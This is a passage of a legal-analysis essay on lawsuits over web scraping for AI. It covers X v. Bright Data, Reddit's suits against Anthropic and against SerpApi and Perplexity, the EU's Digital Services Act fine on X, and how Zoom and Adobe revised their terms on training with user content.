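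Scrapers can overload part of a site even when they make up little of its traffic. Suppose Tradetalk receives 1,000 requests a second, of which 40, or 4 per cent, come from scrapers. One server handles all requests for member profiles and can manage 50 a second. Ordinary readers rarely look at profiles and send it 20 requests a second, but the scrapers send it all 40 of theirs. The profile server now receives 60 requests a second and starts to fail, although other servers have spare capacity.

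X alleged that scrapers forced it to buy 10 to 20 per cent more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year. It said some servers still failed sometimes and users noticed delays. Bright Data objected that buying new servers that work as intended is not damage to the old ones. Alsup answered that X's spending measured how far its original servers had fallen short. He accepted that the cost of anti-scraping staff and software might not count as damage, as in *Intel*, but said the extra servers replaced capacity that scrapers had used up.

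That distinction would have needed testing at trial. A platform that buys spare servers before anything breaks seems to be paying to avoid harm, which is not enough under *Intel*. Alsup avoided this problem partly by relying on X's claim that failures still happened, which he had to assume was true at this stage. The figures also covered all scrapers, but Bright Data had not disputed, for the purposes of this motion, that it would share the blame if scrapers as a group had committed trespass. CTech's *Bright Data countersues Musk’s X, accusing it of monopolizing public data access* reported that Bright Data, in its later answer to the complaint, denied that X spent "an extra penny" because of its requests.

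X also had to show that Bright Data lacked permission to use the servers, which is not easy when a website is open to the public. X pointed to its limits on how much each visitor could view, and alleged that Bright Data evaded them by switching among millions of internet addresses. According to the new complaint, most of X's content had been available only to logged-in users since July 2023, and scrapers used fake accounts to reach it. Bright Data said it used no accounts when scraping. Alsup found X's allegations plausible enough to support the trespass claim and a separate claim of fraudulent business practices.

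### How access claims can restore control over copying

Because X had plausibly alleged damage to its servers, it could also sue again for breach of contract, as long as it complained about Bright Data's access and not its copying. X could also claim that Bright Data had induced customers to break their own agreements with X. For that claim, X sought the subscription fees that Bright Data's customers would have paid if they had not been able to scrape. Bright Data objected that X charged these fees for the data, so the claim was really about copying. Alsup let the claim proceed, reasoning that customers could not have scraped X's servers without access to them, but he warned that the theory might fail once the facts came out.

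If X's access theory had succeeded, it would have restored much of what X lost to preemption. X could not make Bright Data pay for copying posts, but it could have recovered the price of those same posts by suing over how Bright Data and its customers accessed them. The federal judge's ruling that platforms may not forbid copying would then have given little protection to a scraper that had to visit the platform to copy anything.

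Because Bright Data had not opposed three other claims in time, Alsup also let X add them without deciding whether they had merit. One relied on the CFAA, the computer intrusion law at issue in *hiQ*, and another on a similar California statute. The third relied on the anti-circumvention rule, a federal law against bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. McCarthy (2025), in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, observed that a platform usually needs to win on only one theory to get a court order against scraping, while the scraper has to defeat them all.

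Claims about access have limits that a ban on copying lacks. A trespass claim requires damage, so a developer that collected posts slowly, from servers with spare capacity, would have a good defence. Alsup noted in his first order that a scraper may burden a site less than an ordinary browser does, because it can request one item from a page without loading the rest. A developer that trained on a copy someone else had made would not have accessed X's servers, so it would be hard to sue for trespass, though it might still face other claims.

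### Bright Data's antitrust claims

Bright Data answered the new complaint in December 2024 with counterclaims, accusing X of trying to monopolise "public-square data", meaning the public posts and related information that X displays but mostly does not own. CTech quoted Bright Data's allegation that Elon Musk, who owns X, wanted this data for his AI company xAI, founded in July 2023. Bright Data argued that X could not use ownership to stop others from using public posts, so it used its terms to reserve them for xAI's chatbot, Grok, while raising the price of data for everyone else.

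Bright Data also alleged that xAI had approached it in May 2024 for proxy servers and scraping tools to use on other websites with terms like X's. If that is true, xAI was trying to buy the same services that X was challenging in court.

The most important part of the antitrust case concerned X's terms for its own customers, which forbade anyone to "facilitate" a violation of the scraping ban. In May 2024, Alsup had noticed that X added similar wording after first suing Bright Data, and he had refused to let X rely on it. Bright Data now argued that the wording stopped X's customers from dealing with X's competitors.

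A shoe company that advertises on X might want to know what people there say about its shoes. It could buy the data from X or from Bright Data. But the company has an X account, so it has agreed not to facilitate scraping, and buying scraped posts would arguably break that promise. The terms also contained a liquidated damages clause, which fixes in advance what someone must pay for a breach. The company would probably buy from X to be safe, and Bright Data would lose the sale without X having to prove anything against Bright Data in court.

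In April 2025 Alsup found it plausible that no customer bound by such terms would buy from Bright Data or any other scraper, according to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025). The liquidated damages clause strengthened the threat to customers. A fixed sum could also help a platform that struggles to show that a breach caused it a loss, a problem that had defeated X's first contract claim. Preemption could still defeat a claim about copying.

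Bloomberg Law's *X Looks to Beat AI Antitrust Claims From Israeli Data Company* (2025) reported X's argument that antitrust law does not require online services to open their systems to rivals and scrapers, and that it owed its competitors no "free ride". That is a good answer to a demand for access to X's servers, but it does not explain why X should be able to control whom its customers buy from elsewhere. McCarthy, writing before the ruling, thought that X's motives were partly anticompetitive, but that its conduct did not obviously fit the types of antitrust claim that have succeeded in the past. He also thought it would take creativity to put X and Bright Data in the same market.

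Alsup refused to dismiss most of Bright Data's counterclaims, but he did not decide whether they were true. Bright Data would still have had to prove that the market existed, that X dominated it, and that the terms actually kept customers away. Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) described the ruling as a finding that Bright Data's allegations were plausible. Some reports made it sound more final. Vickers (2025), in *X Corp. loses bid to dismiss Bright Data's US monopolization counterclaims*, wrote that the judge had accepted arguments that X unlawfully changed its rules.

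Even so, X was worried enough about the ruling to ask for an immediate appeal. It warned that websites with similar scraping bans could face "crippling antitrust exposure", according to MLex's *X Corp. reply supports quick appeal on US antitrust claims* (2025). That may overstate the danger, because a site that forbids scraping but doesn't penalise customers who buy from scrapers would be in a stronger position than X.

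### The settlement talks and what the courts left open

The companies told Alsup in June 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle (MLex, *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping*, 2025). He paused the case while they worked on the details (Eslinger, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*, 2025). Law360's timeline ends with that pause and lists no trial or final judgment.

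The parties therefore turned to settlement before anyone had tested X's figures on server capacity or Bright Data's account of X's motives. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether copyright law overrides a scraping ban, the ruling that platforms and AI developers most needed. Alsup's orders give a scraper a serious argument for copying public posts, but another judge might not accept it, and the scraper could still face claims over how it gained access to the platform.

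### The European Commission and researchers' access to X

X has used its terms against researchers as well as data companies. In March 2024 it lost a suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had used scraped data in reports critical of X. According to Rub, the court held that the Center could not have foreseen X's main loss, the departure of advertisers, when it accepted the terms in 2019, and that X's contract claim was really a defamation claim. Few commercial scrapers could use the defamation argument, since platforms rarely sue them over what they say.

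The European Union deals with research more directly, through its Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the act. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission objected to X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive, and terms that barred researchers from independently collecting public information, including by scraping. The Commission also found that X's formal process for giving researchers access created obstacles for them.

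X's scraping ban can therefore breach European law even when X has a valid contract with the scraper. But the exception is narrow. The Commission was concerned with research into systemic risks in the EU, and a developer collecting X's posts for a general training corpus would not qualify just by calling its project research. The decision also did not depend on who owned the posts, which had been very important to Alsup.

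IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission gave X 90 working days to fix the problems with researchers' access and the advertising archive. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the EU announced on 15 July 2026 that it had accepted measures X proposed to remedy infringements behind the fine.

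X is still challenging the decision in the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied to support X's case in September 2026, and that the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine.

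## Reddit: licensing users' posts and suing those who do not pay

Reddit's licence from its users is non-exclusive, like X's, so copyright law gives it no right to stop other companies from copying their posts. Reddit has still sold Google and OpenAI access to those posts, and it has sued companies that it accuses of taking them without paying. None of the suits described here claims infringement of users' copyright. Reddit is suing Anthropic in California under contract and other state law. Its New York suit against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity relies mainly on the federal anti-circumvention rule, which X also invoked against Bright Data.

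### From a free API to a paid licence

The change first affected people who made apps for reading Reddit. In 2023 Reddit set a price of 24 cents per 1,000 requests for heavy commercial use of its API, which had been free. Christian Selig, who made a popular app called Apollo, said it had sent 7 billion requests in a month. At the new price that came to about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year, and he shut down the app. Thousands of Reddit's forums temporarily closed in protest, but Reddit kept the charges. Apollo's users were reading Reddit, not training models on it, but the free API they relied on could also be used to copy the site in bulk.

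Companies that wanted to train models needed a separate agreement, and Google and OpenAI each signed one. Reddit could not promise them exclusive access to the posts, but the agreements gave them permission, a reliable supply and some duties. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), a brief in the Anthropic case, describes one of these duties. When a user deletes a post, a channel called the Compliance API automatically notifies every licensee, which is then supposed to delete its own copy. Google's agreement also covers the display of Reddit posts in search results, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, a law firm's summary of the New York case. That part of the agreement later helped Reddit in court.

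Reddit reports its licensing income within "other revenue", which also includes other income, so the figures below are upper limits on what it earns from licensing. Other revenue was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, out of a total of $895 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. It had been $43 million in the previous quarter and $36 million a year earlier, when Reddit (2025) reported growth of 7 per cent. Growth has since risen to 35 per cent. Subtracting Rijo's advertising figures from his total gives other revenue of roughly $165 million over the last four quarters, a little over 5 per cent of Reddit's total revenue.

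Investors have treated this small line of business as if it were much bigger. On 31 July 2026, the day after Reddit reported earnings without announcing a new AI licence, its shares fell 21 per cent, their steepest one-day drop since the company went public. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, attributed the fall to the missing deals, although analysts on the earnings call also worried about traffic from Google Search.

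### The customer that keeps the readers

Those two worries are connected because Google both licenses Reddit's posts and sends it readers. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit's executives were reconsidering the $60 million-a-year licence the companies signed in 2024, and that the two sides were in a standoff over renewing it. StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026), which relayed the report, said the reason was that fewer people click through to Reddit when Google answers their questions with AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with its search results. Bell's *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (2026) quoted Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, complaining that people "don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit".

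The sums involved explain his frustration. Google's fee equals about 2 per cent of Reddit's advertising revenue over the last four quarters, which was about $2.9 billion. If the summaries reduce advertising revenue by more than that, the fee does not cover Reddit's loss. In October Reddit warned that its daily audience of 130 million could fall by a low double-digit percentage before the end of the year if the decline in search traffic continued. Revenue would probably fall by a smaller percentage than visitors because, as Rijo notes, people who log in or use the app account for more than 80 per cent of what Reddit earns from its audience.

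Refusing to renew might not bring the readers back, however, because Reddit still depends on Google to show its pages in search results. The Straits Times reports that Reddit's negotiators want chatbots to credit the site and send users there when they draw answers from it, apparently as a different form of compensation. Huffman told investors that the market for Reddit's data extends beyond Google and OpenAI, but he would not discuss new agreements.

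A company that can copy the posts for free has little reason to accept such terms, so the lawsuits matter to the licensing business.

### What Reddit accuses Anthropic of doing

Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025. Its evidence begins with a paper that Anthropic researchers published in December 2021. The researchers wanted to train a model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, which required many pairs of replies with one marked as better. Reddit's users had been producing such pairs for years by voting on one another's comments. The researchers prepared about 1.1 million pairs, labelling the comment with more votes as better. They also listed more than fifty Reddit forums as having the best data, including ones on gardening, history and relationship advice, according to the suit and Fortune.

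Reddit's more damaging allegation, which no court has tested, is that Anthropic kept crawling the site after saying it had stopped. In July 2024, after Huffman had complained in public, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been keeping its crawler off Reddit since mid-May. Reddit says its logs show that Anthropic's bots returned more than 100,000 times in the following months.

Reddit brought five claims, all under California law:

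- *Breach of contract.* Anthropic accepted the User Agreement each time it or its bots visited the site, and broke it by scraping and by using the posts commercially. Reddit says this cost it licence fees and server capacity, and made it harder to protect its users' privacy.
- *Unjust enrichment.* If there was no contract, Anthropic should still give up what it gained by taking for nothing what its competitors had paid for.
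- *Trespass to chattels.* The bots used Reddit's servers without permission and impaired them. This is the tort that X used against Bright Data.
- *Tortious interference with contract.* Reddit promised its users control over their posts, and Anthropic, by keeping copies outside the deletion system, stopped Reddit from keeping the promise.
- *Unfair competition.* This California statute covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The alleged fraud is that Anthropic said it had stopped scraping when it hadn't.

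The interference claim is the most unusual of these because it treats Reddit's contract with its users as something a scraper can damage. In X's case, the contract with users showed only that X did not own the posts.

### Why Anthropic wanted a federal court

On 3 July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to the federal trial court in San Francisco. It argued that federal copyright law preempts the contract, unjust enrichment and interference claims and parts of the unfair competition claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). It accepted that the law does not preempt the trespass claim. The companies failed to settle in mediation on 1 August, and Reddit then asked the federal court to send the case back to state court.

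Anthropic's argument for federal court could also help its defence. If Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, Reddit would be trying to enforce rights that mostly belong to its users, and Anthropic could rely on fair use. Fortune reports that Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that Claude's training was "a quintessentially lawful use of materials". In the Reddit case, it told the court that Reddit's complaint was about copying posts without paying licence fees, which it called "a quintessential copyright claim" (quoted in MLex's *Anthropic argues for keeping Reddit data scraping lawsuit in federal court* (2025)).

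Anthropic faced a difficulty in moving the case to federal court, because a defendant usually cannot do so just because it has a federal defence. Federal courts can also hear disputes between citizens of different states, but both companies are based in California. The case therefore had to arise under federal law, which a court decides by looking at the plaintiff's complaint, and Reddit had been careful to plead only state law.

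An exception, called complete preemption, applies to the rare federal statute that takes over a field of claims so thoroughly that courts treat a state claim in that field as federal from the start. Ordinary preemption is only a defence, so it can defeat a claim but cannot move the case to federal court. Reddit pointed out that the Supreme Court had recognised complete preemption under only three statutes, none of them about copyright, and that the Ninth Circuit had never decided whether the Copyright Act belongs with them. Without a ruling from the Ninth Circuit, trial judges there have used section 301's test of subject matter and equivalence, so the dispute over removal became an argument over extra elements.

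Anthropic had also cited Judge Alsup's ruling against X. Reddit replied that Alsup had relied on conflict preemption, which is always a defence and can never justify moving a case. That was a good answer for the purpose, but it leaves Anthropic free to use Alsup's reasoning later. (Reddit's lawyers in this dispute are Quinn Emanuel, the firm that once defended hiQ's right to scrape LinkedIn.)

### An extra element in every claim

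Judge Trina Thompson had already written a tentative order in Reddit's favor when she heard argument on 24 March 2026. She pressed Anthropic's lawyer on his position that scraping is equivalent to copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). According to the transcript, he agreed with her that Reddit's agreement allows bots on the site but prohibits scraping, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. The court entered her final order on 30 March.

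Thompson found that Reddit's posts are the kind of material copyright covers, so Anthropic won on the first half of the test, but it lost on the second half for every claim.

On the contract claim, Thompson reasoned that the User Agreement restricts "methods of access" and forbids conduct that impairs Reddit's technical infrastructure, and that copyright law grants no rights over either (Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*). On unjust enrichment, the extra elements were Anthropic's alleged bypassing of technical safeguards, its breach of the access terms and its misstatements about complying with them. The trespass claim survived for similar reasons. The interference claim survived because it concerned users' privacy, not the reproduction or distribution of a work. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) notes that Thompson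 acknowledged that courts dismiss interference claims that merely repackage infringement, but she thought this one did not.

The unfair competition claim rested partly on the trespass and interference claims and partly on Anthropic's public statements. Reddit alleged that Anthropic claimed to honour robots.txt files while its crawler ignored Reddit's. A false statement is a clear extra element because a copyright owner does not have to prove that an infringer lied. A developer that scraped Reddit without making any promises about robots.txt would not face this part of the claim.

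The contract ruling is more open to argument. Thompson treated limits on bots' access to the site as separate from limits on copying, and in principle they are. An agreement could admit bots but forbid them to overload the servers, or ban bots but let people copy everything by hand. But a crawler that collects a page for training copies the page by visiting it, and the licence fee Reddit says it lost is a price for using the posts. X's claim for lost subscription fees had the same weakness.

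Reddit also made the usual argument that a contract binds only its parties. As in X's case, the argument is weak because Reddit's agreement treats everyone who opens the site as a party, including bots.

### What the order decides

Rijo quotes two passages from Thompson that read like a verdict, but points out that they rest on the allegations in Reddit's complaint. Thompson wrote that the court "finds" the two companies "contractually bound" by the User Agreement, and that Reddit had "met its burden of proof" on interference. Anthropic's lawyer had made a similar point about the contract at the hearing, calling it "an allegation of a bargain".

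Thompson had to decide which court should hear the case. That depends on the kind of claims the plaintiff has brought, which a judge can determine by reading the complaint without deciding whether it is true. Nobody had given evidence about how Anthropic's crawlers behaved or whether anyone at Anthropic had accepted Reddit's terms. Having concluded that the federal court had no power over the dispute, Thompson could not decide who won it.

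Anthropic had to show that the case belonged in federal court, and the Ninth Circuit tells judges to resolve any doubt in favour of sending a case back to state court. Any doubt about whether a claim was equivalent to copyright therefore counted in Reddit's favour. Orders like this one generally cannot be appealed, so the Ninth Circuit will probably not review Thompson's reasoning.

Anthropic can still raise preemption as an ordinary defence in San Francisco Superior Court, including the conflict argument that defeated X's claims about copying. It can also deny that it agreed to the terms or that its bots did any damage. According to Rijo, by late September 2026, six months after the order, Anthropic had not had to answer Reddit's allegations on the merits. Crowell & Moring read the order as a sign that AI developers may face state-law claims alongside copyright claims or in place of them,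 but said that how they will fare "remains to be seen". So far, Reddit has mainly won the ability to argue the case in the court it chose, as a dispute about contract and conduct.

### Copying Reddit from Google's results page

Reddit lets Google show pieces of its posts in search results. A scraper that collects them there never opens a page on Reddit, so it is hard to argue that it accepted Reddit's terms by visiting the site. Reddit alleges that several companies did this on an industrial scale. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and a group of data scrapers that includes SerpApi.

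Loeb & Loeb explain how the arrangement allegedly worked. SerpApi sells a tool that runs Google searches and returns the results as data. Google tries to block such tools with SearchGuard, a system that sets tests, such as CAPTCHAs, that a human's browser passes easily and a bot should fail. SerpApi's tool allegedly gets through by sending requests from many internet addresses and imitating ordinary browsers. Perplexity then stores the snippets of Reddit posts in a database, which its model searches while answering questions. This use differs from training, but the same kind of tool can also collect snippets for a training corpus.

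The complaint alleges that in 2024 Reddit demanded that Perplexity stop, and that Perplexity then relied on Reddit's content even more, according to a summary by Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

Reddit's main claims rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the anti-circumvention rule. It prohibits bypassing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and supplying tools for doing so. Section 1201(b) also prohibits supplying tools for defeating measures that protect the owner's rights after someone has gained access, such as software that stops a buyer from copying a film.

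A circumvention claim appeals to platforms because the statute lets "any person injured" bring one, whereas an infringement claim over a post belongs to its author. A circumvention claim also requires no agreement with the scraper, so it offers Reddit roughly what neither its user licence nor its terms could, a claim against strangers over material it does not own.

On 31 July 2026 the federal trial court in Manhattan allowed most of these claims to go ahead. Its answers to the defendants' several objections show how broadly the rule might apply.

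The court read the statute more broadly than SerpApi, which said that only copyright owners may bring such claims. Reddit had also written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself, and it had plausibly lost money because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. The court also gave weight to Reddit's deletion feature, because people write more candidly about addiction or fertility when they know they can delete their posts.

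SerpApi also argued that snippets are too short for copyright protection. The court answered that the rule against protecting short text applies to names, titles and slogans of a few words, and that some snippets are several sentences long.

The harder objection was that SearchGuard does not control access, since any person can read the same results. The court compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house door for residents but not for other visitors. The comparison is imperfect, because SearchGuard lets in everybody except machines. Judge Berzon had reasoned in the *hiQ* case that a public web page has no gate under the computer intrusion law, and Judge Chen had thought that defeating a CAPTCHA was different from getting past a password. Those rulings concerned other laws, so they do not contradict this one. But a scraper that reads a public page may now be safe under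 the intrusion law and still face a claim for getting past the CAPTCHA in front of it.

The court let Reddit's case against Perplexity continue even though Perplexity had left the technical work to SerpApi, because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the search parameters and ran the searches. However, the court dismissed the section 1201(b) claim because SearchGuard keeps bots out but does not control what they do with a snippet once they have it.

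The Manhattan court ruled only on whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would amount to a claim. Appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement, and that could still matter a great deal. The Manhattan court did not choose a side, because it thought Reddit had alleged such a connection anyway. In a court that requires one, a defendant might argue that its use was fair and that the connection is therefore missing, which would bring fair use back into a case that Reddit had framed to avoid it.

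### Google's own suit, and the limits of robots.txt

Google had also sued SerpApi over the same SearchGuard system, but earlier that July a federal court in northern California dismissed its claims. Reddit, which supplies content to Google, could proceed with its case even though Google had built the system. Section 1201 protects measures that operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google does not own most of what it shows in its results. It therefore needed to show that it had the owners' authority, but it alleged that it "ha[d] licenses" without setting out their terms, as Loeb & Loeb explain.

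Reddit said that users license their posts to it on broad terms, and that its agreement with Google restricts what Google may do with the posts and requires Google to protect them from unauthorised access. The Manhattan court held that this was enough, because the owner has to authorise access controls in general but need not have approved SearchGuard or even known about it.

When Ana signed up to Tradetalk, where she posted about the leak behind the tiled wall, she allowed it to sublicense her words. If Tradetalk then licenses them to a search engine on condition that it keep bots out, a court following this reasoning would treat Ana as having authorised the lock, even if she would have been glad for a bot to read her advice. She can still email the post to anyone she likes, but the permission she gave when she signed up would support Tradetalk's claim against people she has never dealt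 with.

internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* draws the practical lesson that companies should write down their partners' uses and security duties. A data licence drafted this way brings in money and also helps the platform sue people who have not bought one. Google's loss may be temporary for the same reason, if it can plead the terms of its own licences in more detail.

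A website still needs some barrier to bring a claim under section 1201. In December 2025 Judge Stein, who is hearing the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken section 1201 by ignoring its robots.txt files. A robots.txt file asks crawlers to stay away, but a crawler that ignores it can get the page just as easily. Stein compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. SearchGuard may have faults, but it does require a bot to do something to get in.

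A small forum can put up a robots.txt file in a few minutes, but it would have to pay staff or an outside service to run a system that detects bots and keeps up with their disguises. Robots.txt can still matter under other laws. Reddit's agreement makes following the file a condition of crawling, and the fraud allegation against Anthropic includes its public statements about honouring such files.

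### Two courts on the same extra element

Reddit had added state-law claims in New York, and there it did worse than in California. The table compares the two rulings.

| Claim | *Reddit v. Anthropic*, California, March 2026 | *Reddit v. SerpApi*, New York, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Not preempted: the terms limit methods of access and protect the servers | Not brought |
| Unjust enrichment | Not preempted: alleged bypassing of safeguards, breach of terms and misstatements | Preempted: essentially about unauthorised copying |
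| Unfair competition | Not preempted: alleged trespass, interference and false statements | Preempted, for the same reason |
| Trespass to servers | Not preempted, as Anthropic accepted | Not brought |
| Interference with users' contracts | Not preempted: concerns users' privacy | Not brought |
| Civil conspiracy | Not brought | Not preempted: requires an agreement to bypass SearchGuard |
| Federal anti-circumvention claims | Not brought | Mostly allowed to proceed |

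The two courts disagree most directly about unjust enrichment. For the California court, bypassing technical safeguards helped make the claim different in kind from copyright infringement. The New York court held that bypassing them did not make the claim different, and that Reddit was really complaining about the reproduction of copyrighted content.

The rulings differ partly because the facts differ. Anthropic allegedly broke an agreement and misled Reddit, while SerpApi and Perplexity allegedly took the posts from a third party's website. The unfair competition claims rested on different law, a broad statute in California and judge-made law in New York. The judges also faced different procedural questions. Thompson had to send the case back if she had any doubt, whereas the New York court considered preemption as an ordinary defence, with no presumption in Reddit's favour. Her finding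 that unjust enrichment survives is therefore weaker support for a platform than it looks, and the Superior Court could reach the New York result without contradicting her decision about where the case belongs.

A platform's contract claim remains safer than its other state-law claims when a scraper has visited its site. If the scraper hasn't, the New York ruling leaves the platform with little beyond the anti-circumvention rule.

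### The case for the scrapers and the case for Reddit

Reddit's users own their posts, which they chose to publish where anyone could read them, and Reddit paid them nothing. If Reddit's terms can stop a developer from copying the posts, Reddit collects money for a permission that copyright law assigns to the users, or that nobody needs if the copying is fair use. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes companies in such disputes as trying to wall off the open internet and set up toll booths. Anthropic makes the same point in legal terms when it says there is "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*).

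Reddit's conduct gives this argument some support. Reddit counts lost licence fees among its damages, and it would presumably reject a scraper's offer to pay only for its use of Reddit's servers.

Reddit replies first that scraping raises the cost of running the site. It pays outside companies to deliver its pages quickly around the world, and they charge by volume, so every bot request adds to the bill. Reddit also compares scraping to stealing from a bookshop, arguing that even if a developer has every right to train on a book, it can't take the book without paying. The comparison would be stronger if Reddit charged people to read posts, but it lets them read for free and objects to the automated copying.

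The hosting argument is sound, but the costs may be small. Reddit's most specific allegation is that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times over several months. Reddit has more than 100 million users a day. If each of them opened only one page, the bots' visits would equal about a thousandth of a single day's traffic. Anthropic's earlier scraping may have been much heavier, and many scrapers together can impair servers even when one alone cannot, but Reddit will need better figures to show that Anthropic's bots impaired its servers.

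Reddit's promise to users about deletion is a better argument. Someone who writes about an illness under a pseudonym and regrets it a month later can delete the post from Reddit, and licensees are supposed to delete it too. An unlicensed scraper has no such duty and may never learn of the deletion. X's appeal to privacy failed partly because X sold much of the same material. Reddit also sells its users' posts, but it can point to licence terms and a working system that extend deletions to buyers' copies. A court could order a scraper to honour deletions without giving Reddit a veto over copying, and that remedy would match the harm to users more closely than a licence fee paid to Reddit.

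Reddit complains that deleted posts may remain embedded in Anthropic's models. The same can happen at Google and OpenAI, which paid for licenses. Through its Compliance API, Reddit tells them to delete a post from their data, but this does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Unless their contracts also require them to retrain, a user who deletes a post after the training run is in much the same position with them as with Anthropic.

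## How companies rewrote their terms to train on their own users' data

Reddit could license its users' posts to Google and OpenAI because its user agreement already gave it broad enough permission. Many other companies had collected their users' content under terms that did not mention AI training, and they began rewriting those terms in 2023. Some of this content was private, so scrapers could not collect it. Tan's *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training* cites an estimate by Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, an AI research institute, that companies like Meta and Google hold private data, such as messages and emails, that could be ten times the size of the public data on the web.

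A company that wants to train on its users' data can change its terms of service and treat everyone who keeps using the service as having agreed. Zoom and Adobe backed down when their customers protested, but Google, X, LinkedIn and Anthropic kept their changes.

### Zoom's clause and its withdrawal

Zoom, the video-calling company, changed its online terms in March 2023, but the change attracted little attention until August. Section 10.2 covered service-generated data, such as diagnostic reports and records of how people use the software. Zoom said it wanted to establish that it owned this data, which it could use for "training and tuning of algorithms and models", according to CIO Dive (2023).

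Section 10.4 caused more alarm because it covered customers' own content, including files and transcripts. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From a Controversial Terms of Service Update* reproduces the clause from an archived copy. Customers gave Zoom a perpetual, sublicensable licence to do almost anything with their content, for purposes that included "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing". Reddit's licence is about as broad, but most Reddit posts are public, whereas a Zoom call may be a session with a therapist or a lawyer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that people were worried about those calls and could find no clear way to opt out.

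On 7 August Zoom added a promise not to train its AI models on audio, video or chat "without your consent". Its chief product officer, Smita Hashim, said the company needed the licence for ordinary services such as recording meetings. ITPro's *Zoom rejects claims AI training policy is mandatory after users vent confusion* gives another example, software that scans webinar invitations for spam.

The promise left it unclear whose consent counted. ISACA, a professional association whose members include privacy specialists, asked whether accepting the terms would count as consent. It also pointed out that a Zoom account holder could choose for everyone on a call. A clinic might agree to share data from its appointments without asking its patients, and an employee in a work meeting could only accept or leave. ISACA thought Zoom had confused agreeing to use an AI feature with agreeing to help train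 one. Zoom told CIO Dive that customers made those two decisions separately.

Zoom backed down on 11 August, and its terms now rule out using customers' audio, video, chat, attachments and similar content to train its own or anyone else's AI models. The restriction applies to what people communicate, so it does not clearly protect the usage and diagnostic data described in section 10.2.

The online terms had never applied to most of the customers with bargaining power. Zoom (2023) explained in its blog post that enterprises, schools and healthcare providers that bought directly from the company had different contracts. For customers on the online terms, the promise has lasted. The terms Zoom supplied to a British government purchasing site in January 2026 still carried the August 2023 date, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, recorded the promise again in August 2026.

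### Adobe's pop-up

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, provoked a similar backlash with a clause that did not mention training. It edited its terms on 17 February 2024, and again few users noticed. In June, a pop-up required users to accept the changes before they could continue using their software (Thacker, 2024, *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash*). Most of the anger was about one line, under which Adobe "may access your content through both automated and manual methods".

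Adobe defined content as anything a user uploads, imports or creates with its products, according to The Stack's *Adobe joins Microsoft in admitting it's now basically spyware*. The definition therefore seemed to cover a client's confidential photographs as well as pictures in a public portfolio. Artists feared that Adobe would look through their unfinished projects, claim ownership of their work, or use it to train Firefly, its set of generative AI tools.

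Adobe first replied that it had meant only to describe its moderation, which now involved more human reviewers. Four days later it announced that it would rewrite the terms, and published the new version on 18 June. The binding text now includes the sentence "We will not use your Local or Cloud Content to train generative AI models", with an exception for work submitted to Adobe Stock, its image marketplace. Adobe also ruled out advertising itself with customers' work, or letting other companies train generative models on it, under its licence to operate the service. PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024) observed that it is unusual for a company to list in a contract what it does not do.

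Zoom had withdrawn an explicit right to train AI. Adobe said it had never trained generative AI on customers' work, so its customers mainly gained a binding promise in place of a vague clause. Scott Belsky, an Adobe executive, told PetaPixel that some of the worst fears were unfounded but people were "justifiably concerned".

The promise does not help Adobe Stock contributors, whose images Adobe used to train Firefly. They cannot opt out, though they receive a bonus payment. One British contributor told VentureBeat that they did not recall any notice that the terms were changing. Adobe also still analyses files on its servers to improve its products unless customers opt out, which users of test versions cannot do.

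Adobe's terms that took effect in October 2025 (Adobe, 2025) keep the promise and the exception. They also let Adobe make further amendments, and a customer who disagrees with one must stop using the software and cancel any subscription.

### The changes that stayed

The table sets the two reversals beside eight changes that companies kept.

| Company and date | Before | After | Default | Notice | Outcome |
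|---|---|---|---|---|---|
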